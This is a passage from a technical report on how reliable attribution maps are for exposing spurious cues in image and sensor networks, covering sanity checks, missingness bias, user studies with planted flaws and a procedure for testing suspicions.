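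The gradient map gives both inputs the same strength. For $y = 1$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are 3 and 2, and gradient times input scores them 3 and −2. Both maps are accurate, because the output does depend on $x_2$. But someone who assumes that a highlighted input must be informative about the label could find that $x_2$ isn't and mistakenly remove it as a fault.

Editing the input doesn't distinguish a suppressor from a spurious cue either. Raising $x_2$ from 2 to 4 while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the score from 1 to −1 and flips the label, just as adding the source tag to the Ferrari image did. Only the spurious cue predicts the label by itself in the training data, as a watermark would if it appeared on 80 percent of dogs and 20 percent of cats, but not if it appeared on half of each. Clark and colleagues point to methods that combine a multivariate model with a separate statistical test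 of each input.

A suppressor can still cause failures. If the sensor behind $x_2$ breaks and reads 0, the error rate returns to 16 percent. The right response is to protect or monitor that sensor rather than train the network to ignore it.

Suppression probably doesn't explain most of the highlighting that Clark and colleagues found. Networks trained without watermarks couldn't have learned to subtract them, yet their maps highlighted watermarks the most.

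### Maps that survive random weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks for whether a map depends on what the network has learned. One check replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and makes a new map at each stage. This gradually erases what the network has learned, so the map should change, but for some methods it barely did.

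*FedXCrop* (2026) ran this check on a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 pictures of apple leaves. It compared the maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For Grad-CAM, randomising only the final classifier lowered the correlation with the original map to 0.39, and randomising the whole network lowered it to 0.18. SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.75 after the first step and 0.81 after the second. It dropped to 0.32 once the randomisation reached earlier layers, and to 0.26 for the fully random network.

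In the trained network, SmoothGrad marked the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did. *FedXCrop* warns that this is less impressive than it seems, because much of a SmoothGrad map reflects the structure of the picture. A brown spot on a green leaf stands out whether or not the network has learned that it means disease. The map may therefore reassure an inspector even when the network relies on something else.

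However, the check is too strict in its early stages. When only the last layers are random, the gradient still passes through trained layers that respond to particular patterns, so some similarity to the original map is legitimate. The result for the fully random network is easier to interpret, and there the two methods had similar results.

A method can also pass the check, because its maps depend on the weights, and still leave out what the inspector needs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that Grad-CAM passes it, along with a related check that randomises the training data. But in the tests on RIVAL10, Grad-CAM's maps failed to show which networks were most sensitive to background noise.

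### The cost of removing pixels

Occlusion and LIME have to fill in the pixels they remove, which can produce a picture unlike any in the training data. SHAP, which estimates the average over switching orders described earlier, has the same problem. The systematic error this causes in the network's output is called missingness bias.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a transformer that detects brain tumours. It classified a whole scan correctly, but its answer changed to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking pushed the answers toward "healthy", even when the researchers avoided the central patches where tumours usually were.

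They measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each label before and after random masking. If $p_c$ is the share of whole pictures that get label $c$ and $p'_c$ is the share of masked ones, the bias is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_c p'_c \log \frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

This is zero if the shares don't change, and 0.37 if the network calls half of the unmasked scans healthy but 90 percent of the masked ones.

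Suppose that each black patch lowers the tumour score by 0.2 regardless of what it covers. This bias adds 0.2 to every occlusion score in the map. It causes a false alarm where a patch of empty background gets a score of 0.2. It also causes a miss where a patch that counted against the tumour, with a true score of −0.2, gets 0 and disappears from the map. If the map covers 100 background patches, their scores add up to 20, far more than a tumour patch with a true score of 1.

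Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network. They multiply its class scores by a matrix and add a constant for each class, choosing these numbers so that the predictions for masked pictures match those for whole pictures as closely as possible. On the brain scans, this improved the rankings that LIME and SHAP produced, and across several medical datasets it often reduced the bias more than retraining did. The correction depends only on the class scores, so it can undo a general drift toward "healthy" but not an error specific to one region. The new map also explains the corrected model, which differs slightly from the one the hospital was using.

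The choice of filler, or baseline, can matter even when the difference is invisible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built a network by hand instead of training it, so that they knew exactly which pixels it used. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common one. The background was a very dark grey (20 on a scale from 0 to 255). Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the researchers' accuracy test when the baseline was that grey, but both failed when it was pure black. Real photographs have no correct baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends publishing every map with the assumptions behind it, such as the baseline.

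Missingness bias also affects the usual way of checking maps. Researchers often insert pixels into a blank picture in the order of their scores and prefer the method whose map makes the output rise fastest. Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of methods with the true ranking. When the hand-built network ignored unfamiliar colours, the rank correlation was 0.42. When they made it react unpredictably to such colours, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.02. For the corresponding test that deletes pixels, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

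### One useful input among many

In a photograph the object usually covers many pixels, but only one of a machine's hundred sensors may matter for a given fault. Small errors in an attribution map are more misleading when so few inputs matter. If the scores of 100 irrelevant inputs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest will typically be about 0.5, which would outrank a relevant input with a score of 0.4.

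*ChaosMining* (2024) tested four methods under such conditions. In its simplest experiments, a formula with one to ten inputs determined the right answer, and the network also received 100 inputs of pure noise. The plain gradient identified the relevant inputs more reliably than integrated gradients, removing one input at a time, or Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT. It also needed the least computation and gave the most consistent results across examples.

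The benchmark also placed small pictures of objects in the middle of much larger images, covering 2 percent of the area. The background was either random noise or a photograph of flowers. The plain gradient usually did best here too, though removing patches beat it when the background was flowers and the object was always in the same place. The networks generally performed better on flower backgrounds than on random noise.

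Integrated gradients handled the two hidden cues better than the gradient did, which seems to conflict with this, but the two methods measure different things. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) finds that methods whose scores must add up to the change in output from a baseline, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, are often less reliable than the gradient for predicting what the network does near a particular input. In *ChaosMining*, too, integrated gradients was worse than the gradient at picking out the relevant inputs, although its scores were closer in size to their theoretical values than the gradient's were to theirs.

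All four methods did better when the network predicted better, which suggests that some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. *ChaosMining* counts any highlighted noise input as an error in the map, but a poorly trained network may really be using noise inputs, either through leftover starting weights or because it has memorised chance patterns in the training data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) has the same ambiguity. In two of its datasets, 15 of the 20 inputs are pure noise, and it measures the share of the total score that falls on them. Either the method or the network could cause a high share, and only changing those inputs and measuring the output would show which.

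### Maps that change while the answer stays the same

Ordinary degradation of a picture can change its attribution map even when the network still gives the right answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, degraded photographs of skin lesions and compared the new maps with the originals by structural similarity, which the driving studies also used. Lowering the contrast left one convolutional network's accuracy at 93 percent, but its Grad-CAM maps had an average similarity of only 0.60 to the originals. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91 to 90 percent, and the similarity of its SmoothGrad maps was 0.62.

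JPEG compression and speckle noise, a grainy error common in medical images, had a larger effect on the networks' accuracy, which fell to between 72 and 83 percent, so the changes in their maps are less surprising. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that severe random noise substantially moved the regions highlighted in a malaria classifier's Grad-CAM maps, while severe blur had much less effect.

How stable a map appears also depends on the method and the measure. The ResNet-50's maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a similarity of 0.95 when contrast was lowered. Coarse, smooth maps have an advantage in such comparisons because they contain little fine detail to change. SmoothGrad was usually more stable than Grad-CAM++ when measured by raw pixel differences.

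An attribution map can change sharply between two versions of an image and be accurate for both. In the example of two cues that hide each other, both gradients are zero when each cue has a value of 1. If fog dims both cues to 0.45, both gradients become 1, while the score drops only from 1 to 0.9. The map goes from blank to bright, but the answer remains "horse". An inspector's verdict based on one photograph may therefore depend on the lighting that day.

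*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training concentrates a network's maps on fewer pixels and makes them more stable under random noise, although it can make them less stable by a measure that takes the network's output into account. In the tests on photographs, adversarially trained ResNets were the networks most sensitive to background noise. An inspector who preferred sparse, stable maps could therefore choose a network that relies more on irrelevant inputs.

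People can also deliberately alter a map without changing the network's answer, so a map that shows no reliance on irrelevant inputs is weak evidence if it comes from someone with an interest in the result.

### One input at a time

Even a perfectly accurate attribution map shows only how a network handled one input. Engineers who worry about noise and changed conditions want to know how the network will handle inputs unlike any they have. Some critics argue that this makes the maps of little practical use. They say a developer could learn as much by sorting the test pictures into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong, then looking for a pattern.

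An attribution map of a tagged horse photograph shows that the tag mattered in that photograph, but not that the same tag would make the network classify a car as a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues learned this by pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car. More maps of similar horse photographs would not have shown it.

Sorting test pictures by right and wrong answers exposes a cue only if the cue is missing or misleading in some of them. ImageNet's validation pictures had the puzzle patterns too, so no errors revealed them. Researchers got the idea of erasing the patterns from a group of similar maps. A map can provide a hypothesis about how a network behaves outside the training data, but it can't confirm one.

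Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, treat a map in this way, as a causal claim to be tested by intervention. They built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews, then deleted the regions each map highlighted and checked whether the detector's score fell more than it did with a random map. Of 17 kinds of map, 12 passed on real photographs with a small AI-made edit, and 8 passed on fully generated ones. They measured no advantage over random for any map with an earlier version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. A method that is informative about one network can therefore be useless for another. Even a pass is only modest evidence, because deleting a region reintroduces missingness bias.

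Kuturin and colleagues found the worst shortcut in that study through a suspiciously high score, not a map. The real photographs were in one file format and the generated ones in another, and a detector trained on them scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.09. When the researchers saved the generated photographs in the same format as the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254.

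## Whether people find a flaw they were not told about

An attribution map exposes a fault only if someone looking at it notices something wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the padding on aeroplane pictures when they went through the maps by hand, even though they were looking for faults. It is hard to tell from published successes how often this happens, because people can't report faults they overlooked. So some researchers have planted a flaw in a network and tested whether people who didn't know about it could find it.

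### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

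The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no maps. The classifier was right on eight and mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions.

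The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, according to three independent evaluators who read the answers.

That is a large change, but 12 students had already thought of the snow without any map, and the two errors probably helped them. A test set from the same source as the training data might contain no such errors. The study also had no control group. The same students answered twice about the same pictures, so some of the improvement could have come from looking a second time or from taking the repeated question as a hint.

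In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations from two text classifiers side by side and asked which would do better in the real world. One classifier was right on 94.0 percent of the ordinary test documents but only 57.3 percent of a new set of web pages. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6 and 69.0 percent on the same two sets. The workers were good at choosing the second, although someone going by test accuracy alone would have chosen the first. But the workers could compare a worse classifier with a better one, and an inspector usually has only one network.

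### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help an engineer who does not know what flaw to look for. They planted three cues in training pictures: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one class. For example, when the task was to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, they put the tag on the pre-puberty class. The other tasks were grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising ten breeds of dog.

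A network trained on such pictures might still ignore the cue, so the researchers measured its reliance directly. They took pictures that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many moved to the cue's class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the network chooses for picture $x$. If adding the tag changes 90 of 100 such X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. This gives a clean comparison, but it leaves out networks that rely on a cue only partly, as the ImageNet network did with the rounded corners on stoles.

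They then compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM), the measure used in the driving studies. Let $E_{\text{faulty}}$ and $E_{\text{sound}}$ be the maps of the two networks, $x$ a picture without the cue and $x^+$ the same picture with it. The three measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{known cue:} &\quad \text{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x^+),\ \text{a map that marks only the cue}\big)\\
\text{unknown cue:} &\quad \text{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x),\ E_{\text{sound}}(x)\big)\\
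\text{false alarm:} &\quad \text{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{sound}}(x^+),\ E_{\text{faulty}}(x^+)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The first score should be high, because an engineer who suspects the tag will look at pictures that have it. The second score applies to an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only pictures without it. If it is high, the faulty network's maps look normal, so the engineer gets no warning. If the third score is high, a sound network's map looks like a faulty network's map.

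The table gives the averages for the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
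| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On this scale, the maps marked the tag reasonably well when it was there, but they didn't reveal the blur even to someone looking for it. The blur result needs some caution, because an appendix table that appears to use the same measure gives values from 0.49 to 0.92.

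Gradient maps also raised false alarms about sound networks. A sound network's map of a tagged X-ray had a similarity of 0.56 to a map that marks only the tag, not far below the faulty network's 0.65. An inspector who saw the tag highlighted could easily have blamed either network. Clark and colleagues later found, similarly, that maps highlight watermarks whether or not a network has learned to use them.

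### What a difference between two maps means

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. The results for guided backpropagation support this, because the faulty network's maps look much like the sound network's, with a similarity of 0.75. For the other three methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks. By the researchers' own reasoning, values this low should have counted as evidence that the maps can reveal such a cue.

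The conclusion may still be right, because low similarity means only that two maps differ. Suppose one network's map of a hand is brightest at the wrist and the other's at the finger joints. Both places are relevant to bone age, so an inspector has no reason to suspect either network and could do no better than chance. In practice, the inspector would have only one of the maps and wouldn't see the difference.

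The measure also lacks a baseline. Two sound networks trained from different random starting weights can produce different maps. If the similarity between their maps is also about 0.37, the faulty network's maps are no more unusual than any other network's. The similarity scores therefore can't show whether people would find the flaw, and finding out requires a test with people.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

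Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing.

Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. The first was SmoothGrad. The second was TCAV, a concept activation method. To use it, a tester collects pictures that share a concept, such as floppy ears or a tag, and fits a linear classifier that separates them from other pictures by the activations $h$ in one of the network's layers. The weights $\theta$ of that classifier give a direction for the concept, and the slope of the class score in that direction,

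$$\nabla_h S_c \cdot \theta,$$

shows how sensitive the class is to the concept. The third kind of explanation ranked the training pictures by their influence on the network's answer.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
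| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The uninformed participants' median rating of the faulty model never fell below the middle of the scale, so no explanation led them to reject it. Among informed participants, only those given TCAV rejected it. Knowing that a spurious cue might be present didn't lower the median rating among participants given SmoothGrad, even though its maps tend to mark a visible tag.

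The explanations were still of some use to the uninformed group. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 3 for the faulty one, whereas with predictions alone it was 4 for both. Participants apparently became more hesitant about the faulty model without rejecting it. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though, and informed participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a higher median than the sound one, presumably by chance.

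Whether people recommend a model is also an indirect measure of whether they noticed its flaw. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that in pilot studies for a different experiment, people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. So some participants who gave the faulty dog classifier a 3 may have noticed the cue and not minded it.

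TCAV's success also depends on someone suspecting the right concept, such as tags, and testing for it. When Adebayo and colleagues tested networks only for clinical concepts, such as particular joints of the hand, they couldn't tell the results for faulty networks from those for sound ones. Attribution maps also require a suspected cue. To confirm that a network relies on a visible cue, the researchers recommend mapping pictures that contain it and explaining the score of the class that the cue goes with.

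### When the cue is missing from the picture

That advice reflects a limit of attribution maps. A map scores the parts of one picture, so it can't show a tag that isn't there. At most, it can mark the place where the tag usually appears. The plain gradient may do this, since adding something there would change the score. But a bright patch over an empty corner means little to someone who doesn't know about the tag.

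In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep and left the test pictures unchanged. The network learned to use the square, so it often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one of these errors mainly highlighted the sheep, so it would have given an inspector no clue to the cause.

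Their method looks for the cause in the training pictures instead. Let $\ell$ be the training error on a picture, and $\nabla_w \ell$ its gradient with respect to the network's weights. This gradient determines how the weights would change if the network trained on that picture. The influence of a training picture on a test picture is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$s = \cos\big(\nabla_w \ell(\text{test}),\ \nabla_w \ell(\text{train})\big)$$

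A small training step that reduces the error on the training picture also reduces the error on the test picture if $s$ is close to 1, and increases it if $s$ is negative. The program ranks all the training pictures by $s$, then differentiates $s$ with respect to the pixels of a chosen training picture. This gives a map showing which parts of that picture affect its influence on the test answer.

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the maps of those pictures marked the square. This alone doesn't show that the maps reflect the network's reliance on the square, because a bold red square might stand out on almost any gradient map, as the watermarks did. Bacha and George got better evidence by varying the share of sheep pictures that had the square. As the share rose, the network made more errors on sheep without the square, and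 the maps gave the square more weight.

They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 without a planted cue. They kept only the highest-scoring 20 percent of a training picture's pixels, took one training step on the result, and measured the error on the test picture. The error fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 percent. The advantage over random pixels shrank as they kept more of the picture and was no longer clear at 70 percent.

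This approach needs access to the training data, which people who buy or download a network often don't have. A person still has to see what the influential pictures have in common, which is easy with a red square in the corner but would be harder with a slight blur.

### A classifier in place of the inspector

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues by separating the question of whether maps contain any information about an unknown cue from the question of whether people can see that information. To answer the first, they replaced the human inspector with a second neural network that classified each map as coming from a faulty or a sound network.

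For each planted cue, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the map-reading classifier on the maps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the maps of the other 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

This design provides the baseline that the similarity measure lacked. The classifier sees maps from many sound networks, so it can learn how much they normally vary. In theory, the lowest average error it can reach, measured in bits, is

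$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(\text{faulty maps},\ \text{sound maps})$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if faulty and sound networks produce the same range of maps and 1 if their ranges never overlap. The researchers reported accuracy because real classifiers didn't get close enough to this minimum for the error to be a good estimate.

The table gives the scores for integrated gradients on the two sets of shapes. The last two columns cover only pictures without the cue, from classes it was never paired with. These pictures would give an inspector the least evidence.

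| Planted cue | dSprites, all pictures | 3dshapes, all pictures | dSprites, unrelated pictures | 3dshapes, unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Noise on every pixel | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

The maps contain information about the flaw even when the cue is absent. Cardozo and colleagues say the maps of unrelated 3dshapes pictures show no obvious sign a person could use, yet the classifier was almost always right.

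They also found a weakness in the similarity measure, SSIM. They made artificial "ideal" maps, which mark the stripe for the faulty network and the shape for the sound one, and compared them with maps of pure noise. The unknown-cue similarity was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one. The classifier's accuracy was 0.82 with the ideal maps and 0.51 with the noise. How badly SSIM fails probably depends on how the maps are scaled, since Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity close to zero between two random images.

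The results don't show that an inspector could find an unknown flaw, even with software. Nobody told the classifier where the cue was, but it learned from labelled maps of 70 networks with the same flaw it later had to detect. An engineer who could train those networks would already know what the flaw was. The near-perfect scores on unrelated pictures also suggest that the classifier may itself rely on a shortcut, some side effect of the two training procedures that has little to do with the cue.

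### Other tests with people

Sixt and colleagues directly tested whether people detect a flaw in a study of 240 participants, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals built from blocks. The animals differed in whether one pair of legs pointed inward or outward, and colour helped predict the label when the legs were ambiguous. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the network relied on both. Moving the legs flipped the network's answer in 42 percent of pictures, and changing the colour flipped it in 7 percent.

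Each participant judged whether five attributes were relevant to the network: the legs, colour, background, posture and block shape. One group saw only pictures sorted by the network's answer and confidence. A second saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered to change the network's score. A third saw concept explanations, which group pictures by patterns inside the network and highlight the matching regions.

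The group with sorted pictures judged 80.8 percent of the attributes correctly, and the counterfactual group 84.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The group with highlighted regions judged 32.2 percent correctly, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. About two thirds of this group missed the colour cue, and 81 percent wrongly thought the background mattered. As with the ship's hull, highlighting the animal can't show whether the network uses its colour or its shape. One participant complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted".

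Ordinary attribution maps have the same limitation as these highlights. The participants had an easier task than a real inspector because the researchers gave them a list of attributes to consider, yet 41 percent of those with sorted pictures missed the colour cue. Some participants reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both animals came in both colours, and most of these participants missed the cue. People who reason this way would also miss most real spurious cues, which are correlated with a label but don't always appear with it.

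*Two4Two* (2021) reported a similar result from a smaller test with an earlier version of the pictures. Of the 30 people who looked at example pictures without maps, 43 percent found a planted colour cue and 47 percent found a planted rotation cue.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeated the husky and wolf experiment with 242 people and a better design. Separate groups saw different kinds of map, no map, or an uninformative map that did not depend on the network. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without maps. The network was wrong on half of the pictures, so someone who always predicted the correct animal would have matched the network's answer half of the time.

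By the third session, people without maps predicted 62.9 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 84.1 percent for those who had studied Grad-CAM maps, 78.1 percent for occlusion and 78.0 percent for SmoothGrad. The uninformative map didn't help, so the benefit came from the maps' content, not from extra attention to the pictures. This gives better evidence than the original study did that maps can help people discover a cue nobody has mentioned.

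But none of the six kinds of map helped in a harder case, where another 241 people had to predict how an ImageNet network would label kit foxes and red foxes. In the third session, scores ranged from 54.1 to 62.6 percent with maps, compared with 58.8 percent without. Whatever makes the network confuse the two species may be smaller, less familiar and harder to name than snow.

Maps can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked people to accept or reject a network's answers about dog breeds. Grad-CAM often highlighted the dog's whole face, which persuaded people to accept wrong answers. People shown maps from another method rejected more of the wrong answers, but apparently because those maps were poor and covered the whole dog or even irrelevant areas,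 which made them less willing to trust the network.

### Ratings of trust

Many studies ask people how much they like or trust an explanation, which is easier than testing whether they can find a flaw. For example, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* showed gradient maps from three networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, their average trust in the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 for an adversarially trained one, and 3.14 for one that was adversarially trained and also smoothed its feature maps. In a side-by-side comparison, 58 percent found the last network's maps the easiest to understand, and one student wrote that such a map "better matches the object".

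None of the networks had a planted flaw, so the students had no right answer to find. Their ratings can't show whether their trust was justified, and the wrong network may even get the higher rating, as the adversarially trained ResNets in the background-noise tests suggest.

Asking people directly about a flaw creates a different problem, because they then know what to look for. For example, Carnemolla and colleagues had 100 online workers rate how far written reports on a classifier reflected the presence or absence of bias.

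Clinical research shows that people's ratings of explanations can differ widely from their performance with them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for clarity and trust, and an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI system's prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, a further gain that could be due to chance. The experiment tested diagnosis rather than detection of a faulty network, but the doctors' answers could be checked against correct ones.

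## Testing a suspicion and repairing the model

If a driving network's attribution map highlights the roadside, an engineer has reason to suspect that the network relies on it. To test this, the engineer has to change the roadside and measure the effect on the steering.

### From a map to a finding

The experiments described so far suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Make maps for many inputs and sort them into groups.
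2. Write down the suspected input and the result that would clear it.
3. Remove that input, insert it into inputs with other labels, and add noise to it alone.
4. Make the same changes to control regions of equal size, and compare the effects on the output.
5. Run the whole system under the noise that its sensors produce in use.

Grouping makes recurring highlights easier to notice, but it works poorly when few pictures break the usual pattern. Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to collections of 1,000 pictures in which some groups had only ten members. It sorted the pictures almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of the background. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark, only 20 percent of the pictures in one small group belonged there. It also sorted some tissue pictures by a black bar that partly covered a few of them, and missed the planted cue, a difference in colour between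 two hospitals. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers mostly drew the boundaries by eye. Finding no suspicious group in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that the network is sound.

The written suspicion should include a place, a property and a direction, such as "dark bushes on the right make the network steer left". Without a written suspicion this specific, almost any result can seem to confirm the attribution map. For example, researchers found explanations for a crash after they had seen where the car crashed.

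For the third step, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, measure sensitivity to a cue by adding it to pictures that lack it. If $X^-$ is the set of such pictures and $h(x)$ is picture $x$ with the cue added, the sensitivity is

$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert$$

Adding a cue is usually easier than removing one, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it and the tester has to guess what was there. The formula gives the size of the change but not its direction, so the tester should also record which class gains.

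The tester needs to try removing cues, inserting them and adding noise, because each test can miss a problem. If either of two cues is enough for a prediction, removing one may not change it. Noise can miss a network's reliance on a bold tag, because the tag may stay visible. Leftover weights on a black border involve no cue to remove or insert, so the tester needs noise to find them.

Control regions show how much of the effect comes from editing the picture at all. Suppose the tester makes the same edit to 19 randomly placed regions. If the suspected region were no different from them, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20. A tester who checks 20 unfounded suspicions this way should expect about one false finding. The controls should also stand out as much as the suspected input does. For a logo, an unfamiliar logo of the same size and contrast is a better control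 than a patch of plain sky.

For the last step, the engineer can film a still scene with the actual camera and subtract the average frame from each frame. This leaves the camera's own noise, including any flicker that many pixels share, which random numbers drawn independently for each pixel would leave out. If the network controls something, the test should be closed-loop and count failures such as leaving the road.

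### Masking the regions that a driving network attends to

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, made removal a step in producing the map. Their network divides each video frame into a 10-by-20 grid and computes an attention weight for each cell. The weights sum to 1, and the network multiplies each cell's features by its weight, so a cell with a low weight has little influence on the steering.

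They expected the attention map to mark too much. A network has to examine the foliage beside a road to establish that it isn't a street sign, and the map marks the foliage even if the network then disregards it. They therefore filtered each map:

1. Scatter 500 points over the frame, with more points where attention is higher.
2. Group points that lie close together in space and time.
3. Draw an outline around each group and set every pixel inside it to zero.
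4. Run the network again, and keep the region on the map only if masking it affected the prediction.

The filter discarded 62 percent of the attended regions in one collection of driving video and 58 percent in another, so an attention map alone would often have led to false alarms. The attention component did not reduce accuracy. On the first collection, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with it and 2.58 degrees for a similar network without it. All of these tests used recordings.

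Kim and Canny use "spurious" for the discarded regions, which had no effect on the output. In this report, a spurious cue does affect the output, so the filter would keep a bush that influences the car's steering. Someone still has to judge whether the remaining regions are relevant.

The filter masks one region at a time, so it could also discard two lane markings from the map when either one is sufficient for steering. Missingness bias can make it keep regions that don't matter. Kim and Canny don't state how large an effect had to be for the filter to keep a region, and they didn't mask control regions to show how much disturbance to expect from masking itself.

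### Searching for noise that makes a robot fail

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta used attribution maps to decide where to put noise. They tested the LeoRover, a small wheeled robot whose neural network steers it around a track marked with coloured tape.

They first grouped 16,048 camera images by appearance and by the robot's speed and turning, and took one image from each of the 51 groups. They made an integrated gradients map of each image, with a black baseline, and added up the absolute scores:

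$$H_{ij} = \sum_{x \in D} |IG(x)_{ij}|$$

Here $D$ is the set of 51 images and $H_{ij}$ is the total for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. Dividing $H$ by its sum gives the probability of placing noise at each pixel.

The search then looks for noise patterns that work on all 51 images. A pattern has at most ten circles, each 3 to 10 pixels in radius, and covers less than a tenth of the image. At each of 1,000 steps, the program picks a saved pattern and adds, removes, moves or resizes a circle, favouring places with high scores. It keeps the new pattern unless a saved one changes the steering more without using more pixels, or changes it equally with fewer pixels. It saves up to 20 patterns.

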